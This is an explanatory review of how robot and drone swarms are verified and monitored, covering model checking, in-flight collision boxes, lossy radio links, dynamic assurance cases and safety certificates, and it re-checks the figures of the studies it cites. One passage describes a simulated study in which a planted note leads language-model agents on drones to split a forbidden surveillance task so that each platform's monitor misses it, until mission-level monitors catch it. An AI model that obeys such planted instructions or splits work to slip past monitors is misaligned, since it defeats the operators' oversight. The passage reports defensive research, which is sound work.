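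The robots could not recognise the red zone, which on the real floor was only an area marked with tape. The zone covers about 11% of the arena. If five robots wandered independently and evenly over the whole floor, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or 91 seconds in a run. The 73 seconds on hardware are roughly what one would expect from robots that ignore the zone and start on the other side of the room. A designer could have predicted the violation by calculation, so the more useful result is how much the model, simulation and hardware differed.

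The simple simulator gave the most optimistic results. It gave robots perfect object detection, used smaller carriers, and removed each carrier once a robot had delivered it. It also implemented the robots' random movement and collision avoidance differently. The physics simulator ran the same code as the real robots and modelled friction, collisions and sensor noise, but its robots still blocked the exit for less time than the real ones. A single factor cannot correct for this difference, because the time with a robot in the red zone was 1.6 times as long on hardware as in the physics simulator, while the time with several robots in the amber zone was four times as long.

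Five hardware runs and ten simulated ones are also too few to show how much of the gap is due to chance, especially since Abeywickrama and colleagues report averages but not the spread between runs. The motion-capture cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, for example when it was underneath a carrier. Position data covered 79% to 90% of the recorded time, and the longest period without data for one robot was 22.8 seconds. The analysis used the nearest available sample for each second, so it could count a robot as blocking the exit after the robot had left, or miss one that had arrived.

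The amber figures are harder to interpret. When preparing data for the model, Abeywickrama and colleagues also counted a robot in the red zone against the amber requirement. The amber figures probably do not follow that rule, because the physics simulator's two amber times total 42 seconds, less than its 46 seconds in the red zone.

In the simple simulator, robots were in avoidance states more often than in working states. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress, though they report no actual livelock. The physics simulations and hardware trials provided evidence only about the fire exit, so they did not corroborate the simulator's finding.

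### Which changes the team tried

The designers made one change in response to the verification work, which was to add a drop-off state to their simple simulator. The verification engineers had pointed out that, without one, a robot carrying something went straight from picking up to searching. The team needed the state to check one of the properties, which concerned how likely robots were to be dropping off carriers in the second half of a run. For future projects, the team plans to have designers and verification engineers review the state machine together before anyone builds the simulation.

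Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed three other changes but did not report testing them. They suggested placing a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit and programming the robots to avoid the area around it. To reduce the risk of livelock, they suggested random timeouts in the avoidance states, like the random waits that could separate two hospital robots in a corridor. They also suggested spreading the robots out more to prevent clusters. The study therefore completed the loop once for the drop-off state but not for the fire exit.

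Testing the beacon would take more hardware runs than the original study used. As with the first swarm's five-run tests, five runs with no robot in the red zone would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 45%. By the 3/r calculation, showing that fewer than 1% of runs have a violation would take about 300 clean runs, or 17 hours of operation plus the time to reset the arena. This would be time-consuming but feasible, and the simulators could first be used to eliminate designs that clearly do not work.

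### What the exhaustive check covered

Model checking explores every state of a model, but the model here summarised runs that the simulators had already produced. PRISM counted 46 states with a robot in the red zone in the model built from the physics simulator, an average of 0.23 over 200 timesteps. That matches the simulator's mean of 46 seconds. The formal model and the physics simulator therefore do not provide independent evidence about the fire exit.

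Averaging also hides the runs that matter most for safety. If all five robots jammed permanently in front of the exit in one of the 1,000 simple simulations, the average probability of any state would change by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would usually leave it in the same band. The recordings would contain the jam, but an exhaustive check of the averaged state probabilities would probably miss it. A jam that happens in one run in 10,000 would probably not be in the recordings.

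This objection does not undermine the study's main conclusion. One recorded entry into the red zone refutes the claim that no robot ever enters it, and the researchers observed entries in both simulators and on hardware. But if PRISM had found no violation, the result would have shown only that the summary contained none. The method is therefore much better at finding violations than at supporting a claim of safety.

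A model could cover unrecorded behaviour if it started from the robots' rules and used simulation only to estimate probabilities such as Pa. The study's state machine would be a reasonable basis, but Abeywickrama and colleagues give its equations only as examples and leave out timeouts. It also omits the robots' positions, which affect both the fire exit and collision avoidance. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) similarly criticises earlier swarm models for omitting physical dynamics that may determine whether unforeseen behaviour emerges. It proposes models that combine discrete switches between activities with continuous motion.

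Another option is statistical model checking, which simulates runs of a model until there is enough statistical evidence for or against a property. *AS2FM* (2025) applies it to robots that use ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software tools. Statistical model checking can handle larger systems than exhaustive checking and finds unusual cases faster than ordinary testing, but it can still miss rare ones. Its results come with a stated confidence level, so a safety case can show how strongly the simulated runs support a claim.

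### Results for any number of robots

The study tested five robots, but a cloakroom for thousands of visitors would need many more. Parameterised verification is the attempt to prove a property for every possible number of agents at once. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it for all systems. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to there being infinitely many systems to check, one for each number of participants.

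Researchers work around this by restricting how agents communicate or which properties they check. They can sometimes find a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more cannot change whether a property holds, so checking systems up to that size is enough. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that a cutoff does not always exist.

Lomuscio and Pirovano's method in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* records even less than counting abstraction does. It follows a few robots exactly and, for the others, records only which states contain at least one of them. There are finitely many such combinations, however large the swarm. Every run of a real swarm has a counterpart in this abstract model, so if a suitable upper limit on a probability holds there, it holds for swarms of every size.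 The model also contains runs that no real swarm could produce, so the result is inconclusive when a limit fails there. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) had applied a version without probabilities to the alpha rule, which Dixon and colleagues had been able to check with only two or three robots.

In one of Lomuscio and Pirovano's examples, robots move along a track and try to stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a position sensor that can be wrong by up to two units in either direction. These robots stop when the reading is at least 20, and signal the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, a sensor has a one in five chance of reading 20. If each of these robots takes one reading per position, the chance that at least one stops everyone too early is 20% with one sensor and 79% with seven. For an unlimited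 number, the abstract model gives an upper limit of 100%. Like the e-puck swarm, this swarm becomes less reliable as it grows, but here all the robots are working within their specifications.

In another example, robots search for food and carry it to a nest. The method established that, for any number of robots, the chance of a delivery in fewer than ten timesteps is at most 90%. Adding robots cannot raise this limit because each timestep in the model is one action by one robot, so a larger swarm does not get more done in ten timesteps. A safety case could not use this result as a claim about ten seconds of real operation.

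The cloakroom would be difficult to fit into such a model. Lomuscio and Pirovano let a robot act alone, with a shared environment, or with all the other robots, but not react directly to one particular neighbour. The number of robots also has to stay fixed during a run. Their food-gathering model had 767,000 states, and a model's size can grow exponentially with the number of states per robot. If the small arena were divided into 25-centimetre squares, each cloakroom robot would have about 225 positions and six activities, or 1,350 states, which gives about 10⁴⁰⁶ possible sets of occupied states.

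Restricting a model enough to get a definite answer can also make it less realistic. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots on a ring with any number of positions. They proved that a program can always decide whether a safety property holds if the robots all move in step. If each robot moves in its own time, as real robots do, the problem is undecidable except for a particular class of algorithms.

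Memory causes similar problems, because a cloakroom robot has to remember which ticket its box belongs to, and ticket numbers have no upper limit. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) considers whether any agent in such a system can reach a given state, for example a forbidden one. The problem becomes decidable if each agent stores only one such value, or if all agents share a single one. But with one value per agent, the procedure's worst-case running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

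### Deriving the robots' rules from the requirements

All these methods check rules that somebody has already written. Synthesis instead generates a controller from the requirements, which would remove some of the trial and error in swarm design. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear shift towards using model checkers for synthesis. The designer models the choices open to a robot and the probable results of each, then writes the desired behaviour in temporal logic. The model checker searches for a policy that meets the specification, and can balance competing goals such as battery life and speed.

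Researchers have begun to extend synthesis to groups. *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (2025) presents an efficient algorithm for requirements about how agents distribute their time in the long run. This could help spread robots around a cloakroom, but a long-run average is not enough to protect a fire exit. Robots that blocked the exit only 0.1% of the time would still block it for about 86 seconds a day, possibly all at once.

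*Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms* (2026) derives each machine's program from a protocol for the whole group. It also shows how to combine separately designed swarms through shared roles, so engineers can reuse the machines from each. This supplies part of the method that swarm engineers lacked in 2005. The method guarantees that the machines eventually follow the protocol. That would suit a requirement that every jacket gets back to its owner, but not a requirement that robots never block the fire exit, since a robot could block it temporarily.

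Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to build a tool that uses their formal properties to set the parameters of swarm behaviours automatically. They expect changing and possibly hostile surroundings to be a major difficulty. The tool would also need a better model than the simple simulator. A controller tuned in that simulator to keep the exit clear could still fail on real robots, which spent about five times as long in the red zone as the simulated ones.

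## A drone swarm that checks for collisions in flight

The cloakroom researchers checked their robots before deployment, so their results covered only the situations in their models, simulators and trials. Runtime verification continues the checking while the system operates. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) defines it as checking a running system against formal specifications, using the events that the system emits. The monitor only has to examine the swarm's present joint state and what could follow from it in the next few seconds, rather than every possible joint state. But it has to finish each check in time, using whatever computers and radios the robots can carry.

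In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tried this outdoors on eight identical four-rotor drones. Each carried a GPS receiver, a low-power radio and a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Outdoor tests on this scale are rare. Of 330 recent swarm papers that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, 8% reported an outdoor experiment and 1% reported flying more than three drones.

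### Comparing boxes

The method comes from Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, whose tests were all in simulation. In the 2026 version, each drone repeats the following steps every half second:

1. It estimates its position and velocity, allowing for errors of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second.
2. It computes its reachable set, meaning all the positions and velocities it could have during the next 4 seconds, and simplifies this to a box.
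3. It broadcasts the box, with the times between which the box is valid.
4. It compares its own box with each box it receives, ignoring any that have expired.
5. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

Suppose two drones fly towards each other along a line at the same height, each at 5 metres per second, and start 58 metres apart. The first drone starts at 0 metres on the line. Its box starts at −1.5 metres, in case the drone is slightly further back than GPS indicates, and ends at 1.5 + (5 + 1.5) × 4 = 27.5 metres. By the same calculation, the second drone's box runs from 30.5 to 59.5 metres. The boxes are 3 metres apart, so both drones fly on. Half a second later, each drone has moved 2.5 metres. The boxes run from 1 to 30 metres and from 28 to 57 metres, so they overlap and the drones brake. The drones are still 53 metres apart and would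 otherwise have met in 5.3 seconds.

A drone that is speeding up needs a more careful calculation. The method, called face-lifting, pushes each face of the box outwards at the highest speed the drone could reach during a time step. If a drone accelerates from 5 to 9 metres per second over 4 seconds, it travels 28 metres. A single 4-second step assumes 9 metres per second throughout and gives 36 metres. Two steps give 32 metres and four give 30. The drone starts with one step and keeps halving the step length while it has time. Even an early result is cautious, because it overestimates how far the drone could travel.

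The boxes are simple to send and compare, but they cause false alarms. If one drone crosses a point after 1 second and another after 3.5 seconds, they miss each other easily, but their boxes overlap because each covers the whole 4 seconds. The size of a box also depends on the drone's direction. At 10 metres per second, a drone flying due north has a box of about 49 by 15 metres, while one flying north-east has a box 37 metres square, with nearly twice the area.

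Phillips and colleagues want drones to be able to fly closer together than conventional aircraft systems allow. But with their settings, even a hovering drone should have a box 15 metres wide, because the velocity margin adds 6 metres on each side over 4 seconds. Two hovering drones would have to be at least 15 metres apart in some direction to avoid triggering each other.

The box also assumes that the drone will keep moving roughly as it is now, so it doesn't contain everywhere the drone could physically go. A hovering drone that suddenly accelerates at 4 metres per second squared would leave its box after about 2 seconds. It would have sent three newer boxes by then, so the method still works as long as some of them arrive. Braking in a straight line is safer than swerving in this respect, because the drone stays inside the box it has already announced.

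### Two rounds of flights

Phillips and colleagues wrote their first program in Python, but it was too slow, so they had to rewrite it in C++ before they could test the design properly. They also rejected central collision checking because the radios were too unreliable.

Phillips and colleagues then chose the settings in simulation, running the same software they later installed on the drones. The simulated drones could fly at up to 10 metres per second. Looking 4 seconds ahead and checking every half second gave the drones enough time to detect a collision and stop. After about 0.004 seconds of computing, further refinement shrank the box by less than the GPS error, so they limited computing to 0.005 seconds. But the simulated network had none of the delay or message loss of real radios.

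In the first phase of flights, the computation took up to 0.016 seconds, overrunning its limit by about 0.010 seconds. The program started another round of refinement whenever any time remained, although each round takes almost as long as all the earlier rounds together. Phillips and colleagues measured run times on a Raspberry Pi and fitted a curve to them. With a 5% margin, the predicted total for n rounds, in microseconds, is

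438 × e^(0.654n).

Three rounds should take 3.1 milliseconds and four should take 6.0, so a drone with a 5-millisecond limit should stop after three. In the second phase, which used this prediction, the longest computation took 5.3 milliseconds, exceeding the limit by 0.3 milliseconds.

This is a clear example of a test result changing a design, but the original overrun was only about 2% of the half-second period. The radio was a much larger problem. Messages took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average in Tran and colleagues' simulations but 300 to 600 on the real drones, where only about 60% of the expected messages arrived. Two of the eight drones also had worst-case delays of 0.9 to 1.0 seconds, compared with about 0.6 for the others, despite identical hardware and software.

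In the second phase, the worst delays rose to between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. Phillips and colleagues give no cause for the increase. With the 4-second look-ahead, a box that arrives 2.8 seconds late is still valid for 1.2 seconds, but it would have expired under the 2-second look-ahead that Tran and colleagues had used. The 4-second setting therefore left enough margin for a problem that the simulation had omitted.

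### When messages do not arrive

A drone that receives nothing from a neighbour detects no overlap and flies on. If the neighbour is hovering in its path, the approaching drone has to receive one of the neighbour's later messages in time to brake. Phillips and colleagues calculated that if each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. They therefore wanted the neighbour to have time to send five messages before a collision.

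If a drone sends a message every T_v seconds, it sends the fifth one 4T_v seconds after the first. With a delay of τ, and a collision T seconds away, the fifth message arrives in time only if

4T_v + τ ≤ T, so T_v ≤ (T − τ)/4.

For a look-ahead of 4 seconds and a delay of half a second, the longest acceptable interval between messages is 0.875 seconds. The published formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, which gives 1.125 seconds. This seems to be a mistake, because the fifth message would be sent 4.5 seconds after the first, by which time the drones would have collided. The half-second interval used in the experiments is short enough under either formula. But at the second phase's worst delay of 2.8 seconds, only three messages would arrive in time, and the chance of losing all three is 6.4%.

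If we ignore delay, a drone sends eight messages in 4 seconds. If losses are independent, the chance that all eight are lost is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. This figure is also optimistic because a drone needs time to stop after it receives a message.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. The 40% is an average, and some pairs of drones may have much worse connections than others. If half the pairs lose 10% of messages and half lose 70%, the average is still 40%, but the chance of losing eight in a row rises to about 2.9%. A drone's own body can also block its radio signal. *Towards Robust and Efficient Communications for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes a flight in which about 8% of packets between two drones failed, mainly for this reason, and the signal weakened at the same viewing angles each time. Two drones that hold the same headings could therefore lose several messages in a row.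 Commercial radio equipment on the same route had similar dips in signal but lost no packets.

A broken connection also takes time to recover. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (Baltaci, Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured reconnection time of a "few seconds" for a drone-to-drone network. That network used a different, Wi-Fi-based radio, but a similar interruption could outlast the 4-second look-ahead.

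Engineers often represent such losses with a model that switches between a good state and a bad one. *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott* (2026) describes these two-state models as widely used for bursts of packet loss, with independent loss as the common baseline in research on control. In the simplest version, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad state. If the connection is bad 40% of the time and a bad spell lasts L messages on average, the chance of losing eight in a row is

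0.4 × (1 − 1/L)⁷.

When bad spells last five messages on average, or 2.5 seconds, this is 8.4%, more than a hundred times the figure for independent losses. Repeating a message then helps much less. Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, simulated teams of four agents that lost 40% of their messages. Sending everything twice raised task completion from 55.0% to 86.1% when losses were independent, but only from 58.3% to 68.3% when they came in bursts.

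Phillips and colleagues' drones logged every box they sent and received, so the data needed to measure how lost messages cluster probably exist. A safety case for the swarm should include the longest gap between messages on each connection, because the average loss rate alone cannot support the 99% figure.

Tran and colleagues did prove that their collision check is sound, meaning that when it finds a pair of drones safe for a stated time, they are. But the proof applies only after both boxes are available and while they remain valid. It doesn't cover a neighbour whose messages never arrive, and no better algorithm can remove this gap completely. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues proved that when messages can be suppressed, a monitor cannot have all three of these properties:

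- It never gives a false all-clear or a false alarm.
- It never answers "unknown".
- It always answers by its deadline.

The proof compares two situations that the monitor cannot tell apart. In the swarm, when a drone receives no messages from a neighbour, the neighbour may be on a collision course with its messages blocked, or it may have landed. The drone has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and either definite answer is wrong in one of them.

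A safer drone could therefore treat prolonged silence as "unknown" and slow down, though it would lose time. If it slowed after missing four messages in a row from any neighbour, then with seven neighbours and independent losses of 40%, it would be flying slowly about 17% of the time. Waiting for eight missed messages would reduce this to about 0.5%, but by then the 4 seconds would have passed.

A drone would also have to announce when it lands. In simulated missions, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues found that a monitor that treated silent members as gone gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated them as still present gave none, but failed to answer 27 questions that it could have answered. Reporting joining and leaving as messages eliminated both problems.

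Another option is for the robots to avoid one another without radio communication. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) proposes a method for this. A safety case for such a swarm would presumably depend on the robots detecting each other reliably, which is not necessarily a weaker assumption than reliable radio.

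### 140 forced collisions

To test the whole system, Phillips and colleagues had the drones track targets on the ground over an area of 7,800 square metres. The ground station then ordered all the drones to the same latitude, longitude and altitude, as a faulty swarm controller might. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

By the 3/r calculation, 140 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 2%. Testers would need more than 4,000 forced collisions without a miss to confirm the 0.07% rate that independent losses would imply.

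The 2% upper bound assumes 140 independent trials. The total number of individual drone flights was also 140, including 48 in six flights by the full group of eight, so each drone in a group may have counted as one trial. Drones that receive the same order at the same moment share the same weather and radio channel, so their results may not be independent. If the other 92 drone flights were in groups of two to seven, there were between 20 and 52 group flights in total. Counting each group flight once would raise the upper bound to between 6% and 14%.

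The test was also easier than some real encounters. When eight drones converge on one point, each has seven neighbours whose boxes will soon overlap its own, and a message from any of them can make it brake. The chance of losing a single message is 40%, but if losses are independent, the chance of losing all seven is about 0.2%. When two drones meet away from the rest, each relies on the other's messages, so tests of isolated pairs would be more informative about message loss.

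The average warning time does not show the shortest warning, which matters most. If a drone at 10 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1 second. A single warning of 0.8 seconds would therefore be too late, even though the average of 3.2 seconds is ample. The tests also provide little information about false alarms, because the planned mission included no manoeuvres that should have set off the check.

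### How many drones the method could handle

In each period, a drone has to compute and encode one box, then decode and compare one from every other drone. If the first task takes a seconds and the second takes b seconds per box, N drones can finish within the period T_v only if

a + (N − 1)b ≤ T_v, so N ≤ (T_v − a)/b + 1.

Phillips and colleagues used the longest times from the first phase and a period of 0.5 seconds, and reported a limit of 3,968 drones. The times they published give different results:

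| Longest time on any drone | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Encoding it | 0.016 ms | 0.008 ms |
| Decoding a received box | 0.13 ms | 0.072 ms |
| Comparing it | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |
| Limit on swarm size for a period of 0.5 s | 3,409 | 633 |

For the first phase, b is 0.142 milliseconds, so the limit is (500 − 16)/0.142 + 1, or about 3,409. Rounding in the published times is too small to explain the difference from 3,968. Comparing two boxes took about 60 times as long in the second phase, which reduces the limit to 633 even though computing a box was faster. Phillips and colleagues do not restate the period for the second phase. If it was 1 second instead of 0.5, the limit would be 1,272.

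None of these numbers is a realistic swarm size, because the formula leaves out radio communication. Tran and colleagues had included the time to transfer each message and found a limit of 64 to 168 drones, but with transfer times of only 1 to 3 milliseconds. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the network would fail long before the processors did.

A rough calculation supports them. Each box contains 14 numbers, made up of two times and the upper and lower limits for three position and three velocity values. At 32 bits per number, a box takes 448 bits. A swarm of 633 drones sending two boxes a second each would produce about 570 kilobits per second. Zigbee, a common standard for low-power mesh radios, has a maximum raw rate of 250 kilobits per second, which 279 drones would fill. Addresses, gaps between transmissions and messages relayed between drones would reduce that number. By the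 same calculation, the eight test drones needed only about 7 kilobits per second, yet 40% of their messages failed to arrive.

Phillips and colleagues suggest very large swarms would need to give each drone its own time slot for transmitting. Better radios would also help. The drone-to-drone network that Baltaci and colleagues tested had a round-trip delay of about 5 milliseconds. But Phillips and colleagues rejected more capable radios because their power use would make flights much shorter.

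Adding backup connections doesn't ensure that data arrives in time. Baltaci and colleagues combined their drone-to-drone link with a private 5G network and a satellite link. The drone stayed connected when individual links failed, but data often arrived too late for real-time use. The protocol delivered everything in order, so it held back new data until older, missing data arrived. In collision checking, a new box replaces the old one, so a drone should use the latest box at once and never wait for a lost one.

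### Drones that stay apart but fail their mission

After a forced collision, the drones waited for a person to send the all-clear, so an operator whose ground link had failed could not restart the mission. Under the published margins, the boxes of two drones that stopped 12 metres apart would still overlap while they hovered, so the drones might brake again as soon as the operator cleared them. This would be a liveness failure much like that of the two hospital robots in the corridor. Phillips and colleagues suggest replacing the stop with planned detours that disrupt the mission less, but a detour could take a drone outside the box it last announced.

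Braking can also create hazards that comparing boxes does not cover. A drone might stop above a busy road or in the path of a rescue helicopter that does not broadcast boxes. The drones also get their positions and clock settings from GPS, so interference could corrupt all the boxes at once. Comparing the boxes might not reveal this common-cause failure.

Some rules apply to the whole mission and cannot be checked by comparing pairs. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) studied such rules in a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. A language model on each platform chose that platform's tasks, while conventional software did the steering. The mission order prohibited the swarm from compiling a complete profile of a protected site without approval. An attacker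 planted a note telling the swarm to divide the work, and the language models followed it. One platform collected coordinates, one took images, one recorded communications and one mapped access routes.

Each platform was allowed to do its own part, so the four individual monitors found nothing wrong. They also missed the excessive radio use, because each platform transmitted at most 300 bytes, below its own limit, although the total exceeded the swarm's limit of 900. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues therefore added monitors at two higher levels, one for each squad and one for the mission, which combined the reports from the monitors below them. The mission monitor detected both violations and a third, in which a drone entered a sensitive zone without authorisation. It also identified the platforms responsible.

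They repeated the mission with one report missing and then with one platform jammed. The three runs contained nine violations. An ordinary central monitor found six and wrongly reported the other three as safe. The new monitor also found six, but it marked the other three as "unknown" because it could detect that reports were missing. On missions without violations, the same faults caused no false alarms.

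The results come from simulations built to test these situations. The method assumes that platforms report their own actions honestly, and it can detect only violations of written rules. The study included a rule that every sector must be observed regularly, which would reveal a swarm that had stopped making progress. The monitor would not detect that a hovering drone was blocking a helicopter unless the mission policy mentioned it.

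Mission monitoring is also too slow to replace the collision check. When Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues treated a platform as silent after 2 seconds, they got about three false warnings per mission. Waiting 5 seconds reduced this to about one every two missions, and waiting 10 seconds eliminated them, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to detect real jamming. That delay is usually acceptable for a commander deciding whether to continue a mission, but it is too long for two drones on a collision course, because the boxes they exchange expire after 4 seconds.

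## Safety arguments that are updated as the system changes

Flight tests led Phillips and colleagues to change their drones' software, and each such change can make a safety case out of date. Updating the safety case is usually manual work. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which practitioners worked out the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of which evidence supported which claim.

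In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers design, operation and later modification. They have built only the design phase and demonstrated it on models of a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

### One change to an inspection robot

The robot visits a series of waypoints, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must stay out of forbidden zones and end the mission if its battery runs low. A separate controller, the safety wrapper, sets the robot's mode. In Patrol mode the robot drives at full speed. A warning-level reading switches it to Caution mode, in which it drives slowly. After a critical reading it halts and waits for people to retrieve it.

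Abeywickrama and colleagues model the robot in both RoboChart and PRISM. RoboChart is a language for describing robot software as state machines, which a model checker can test against logical rules, for example that the right speed command follows each radiation reading. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the cloakroom study, calculates how likely each outcome is.

In the PRISM model, the mission takes four moves and the battery starts at 100%. A move uses 20 percentage points in Patrol mode and 10 in Caution mode, and the robot aborts if it has less than 30% left before a move. Each move carries a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone. Each new location has an 8% chance of warning-level radiation and a 2% chance of critical radiation.

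Suppose engineers fit a heavier sensor, which raises the battery use in Patrol mode from 20 points per move to 25. The change would pass through these steps:

1. An engineer edits the battery use in both models.
2. The model checker tests the RoboChart rules again. They should still hold, because the robot follows its route and aborts when the battery is low, as required.
3. The engineer saves the file of PRISM properties. This triggers a plugin called PRISM2GSN, which runs PRISM again. The plugin watches only the property file, so editing the model is not enough.
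4. The plugin reads the results and rebuilds the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Each property gets its own sub-goal, with the formula as context and the result as evidence.
5. The engineer links the RoboChart results by hand and adds tags for later monitoring.

Before the change, the battery falls to 80%, 60% and 40% over the first three moves, which leaves enough for the fourth. By hand calculation, the published model gives the mission about a 93% chance of success. With the change, the battery is at 25% after three moves, so the robot aborts one move short. It can finish only if a warning-level reading has already slowed it down, and the chance of success falls to about 7%. The robot still obeys its safety rules but rarely satisfies its liveness property.

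### What the tool leaves to people

The regenerated argument would contain the 7% figure, but nothing would mark it as a problem. The published property has PRISM calculate the probability of success but sets no minimum, so no result can fail it. Someone would have to choose a minimum, such as 90%, for PRISM to report the 7% as a failure.

People also have to check that each formula matches its description. One published property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Its formula is

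`P>=1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]`

This check requires every mission to include a warning-level reading while the robot is in Caution mode. Fewer than 29% of missions would have even one warning-level reading, so a perfect controller would fail.

The two models also differ in how the safety wrapper works. In the RoboChart model, a speed command must come straight after each reading. In the published PRISM code, the wrapper and the navigation software can act in either order with equal probability, so after half of all critical readings the robot drives on before the wrapper can stop it. If the wrapper always acted first, more missions would end in a halt and the chance of success would fall from 93% to about 90%. Rerunning both checks would not reveal this difference, because neither compares the two models.

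Other researchers have automated more of the process. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026), Yan, Foster and colleagues generate the formal checks from requirements written in restricted English and insert the results into the safety case automatically. People still have to restate a requirement when it changes. Wei and colleagues developed a tool that traces changes in engineering documents to the parts of the safety case they affect.

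Abeywickrama and colleagues have only proposed the other two phases of their framework. During operation, monitors would reopen a claim if an assumption failed or if confidence in the claim fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After a modification, the tool would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then decide which evidence to replace first, based on its cost and its importance for safety.

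### Testing the argument in operation

Denney, Pai and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center have developed the operational side further with what they call dynamic assurance cases. They are particularly concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax precautions to improve performance. Because no accident follows, the system seems safe even though the risk has risen.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation, to check whether claims in the safety case still hold. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which the metric applies.

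One example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. A safeguard should disengage the network if the markings are obscured. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, so its estimated reliability was 75%. The indicator allows at most two failed disengagements in ten taxi operations.

Suppose operators let the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts, and four disengagements fail in the next ten operations. This breaches the threshold. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones:

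(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71.4%.

They also raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% (10 in 200) to 6.7% (14 in 210). Together, the two changes raise the calculated risk of leaving the side of the runway by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations.

In the presentation *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) say that if the overall risk has risen but is still below its target, the organisation can improve the safeguard or accept the risk. If the risk is above the target, the organisation should stop operating, reassess the risk and redesign the system or add safeguards. In a continuation of the taxiing example, operators also relax the emergency braking, and the calculated risk rises to 15 times its original level. This exceeds the acceptable limit, although no aircraft has left the runway.

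The indicator would cause many false alarms. If the safeguard still worked 75% of the time, three or more failures in ten operations would occur in 47% of periods. A threshold of 33 failures in 100 operations would reduce false alarms to about 3%, but operators would wait ten times as long for each result.

The calculation also counts the other six operations as successful disengagements, although the safeguard was not needed in them. It assumes that the markings were obscured in only four operations, and the safeguard failed in all four. Counting only those four gives a reliability of 24/36, or 67%, and the overall risk rises by roughly 70% instead of 49%. An indicator for a safeguard should therefore count how often it was needed.

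### Machines from different makers

An organisation that controls the whole system can update its safety case fairly easily. This is harder when a farmer connects a tractor to another company's baler, which then controls the tractor's speed and steering. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2015, notes that such products worked only for particular pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together. Analysing every possible combination in advance was not feasible.

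A modular safety case has a separate argument for each machine or component and states what each needs from the others. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. The argument for this component depends partly on correct input from other components. If the component uses an infrared camera, the argument also depends on the worker's body heat being detectable through clothing. No other component can guarantee that, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear.

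Engineers can express these dependencies as assume-guarantee contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines such a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption and G is a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if it delivers G whenever A holds, and it does not have to deliver G when A is false.

Schneider and colleagues propose that each machine carry a digital dependability identity, a machine-readable safety case that the maker maintains throughout the machine's life. They developed conditional safety certificates as a first version. A certificate lists the guarantees a machine can give, its demands on other machines, and the evidence it must collect while running. Experts check the argument for every guarantee in advance, so when the machines connect, they only have to check which conditions are true.

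The baler could have several guarantees for the same hazard, such as the tractor suddenly accelerating from a standstill. Full automation would require a higher level of safety integrity near houses, where bystanders are more common, than in a remote field. If none of these guarantees were available, the baler could still offer a very limited service without automatic steering. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes more than ten years of research on these certificates and their application.

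### When a guarantee is withdrawn

In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) wrote certificates for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the follower's speed. The follower has overall responsibility for safety because only it can open the gap automatically if communication fails.

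| Condition of the leader's sensors | Leader's guarantee | Service the follower can offer |
|---|---|---|
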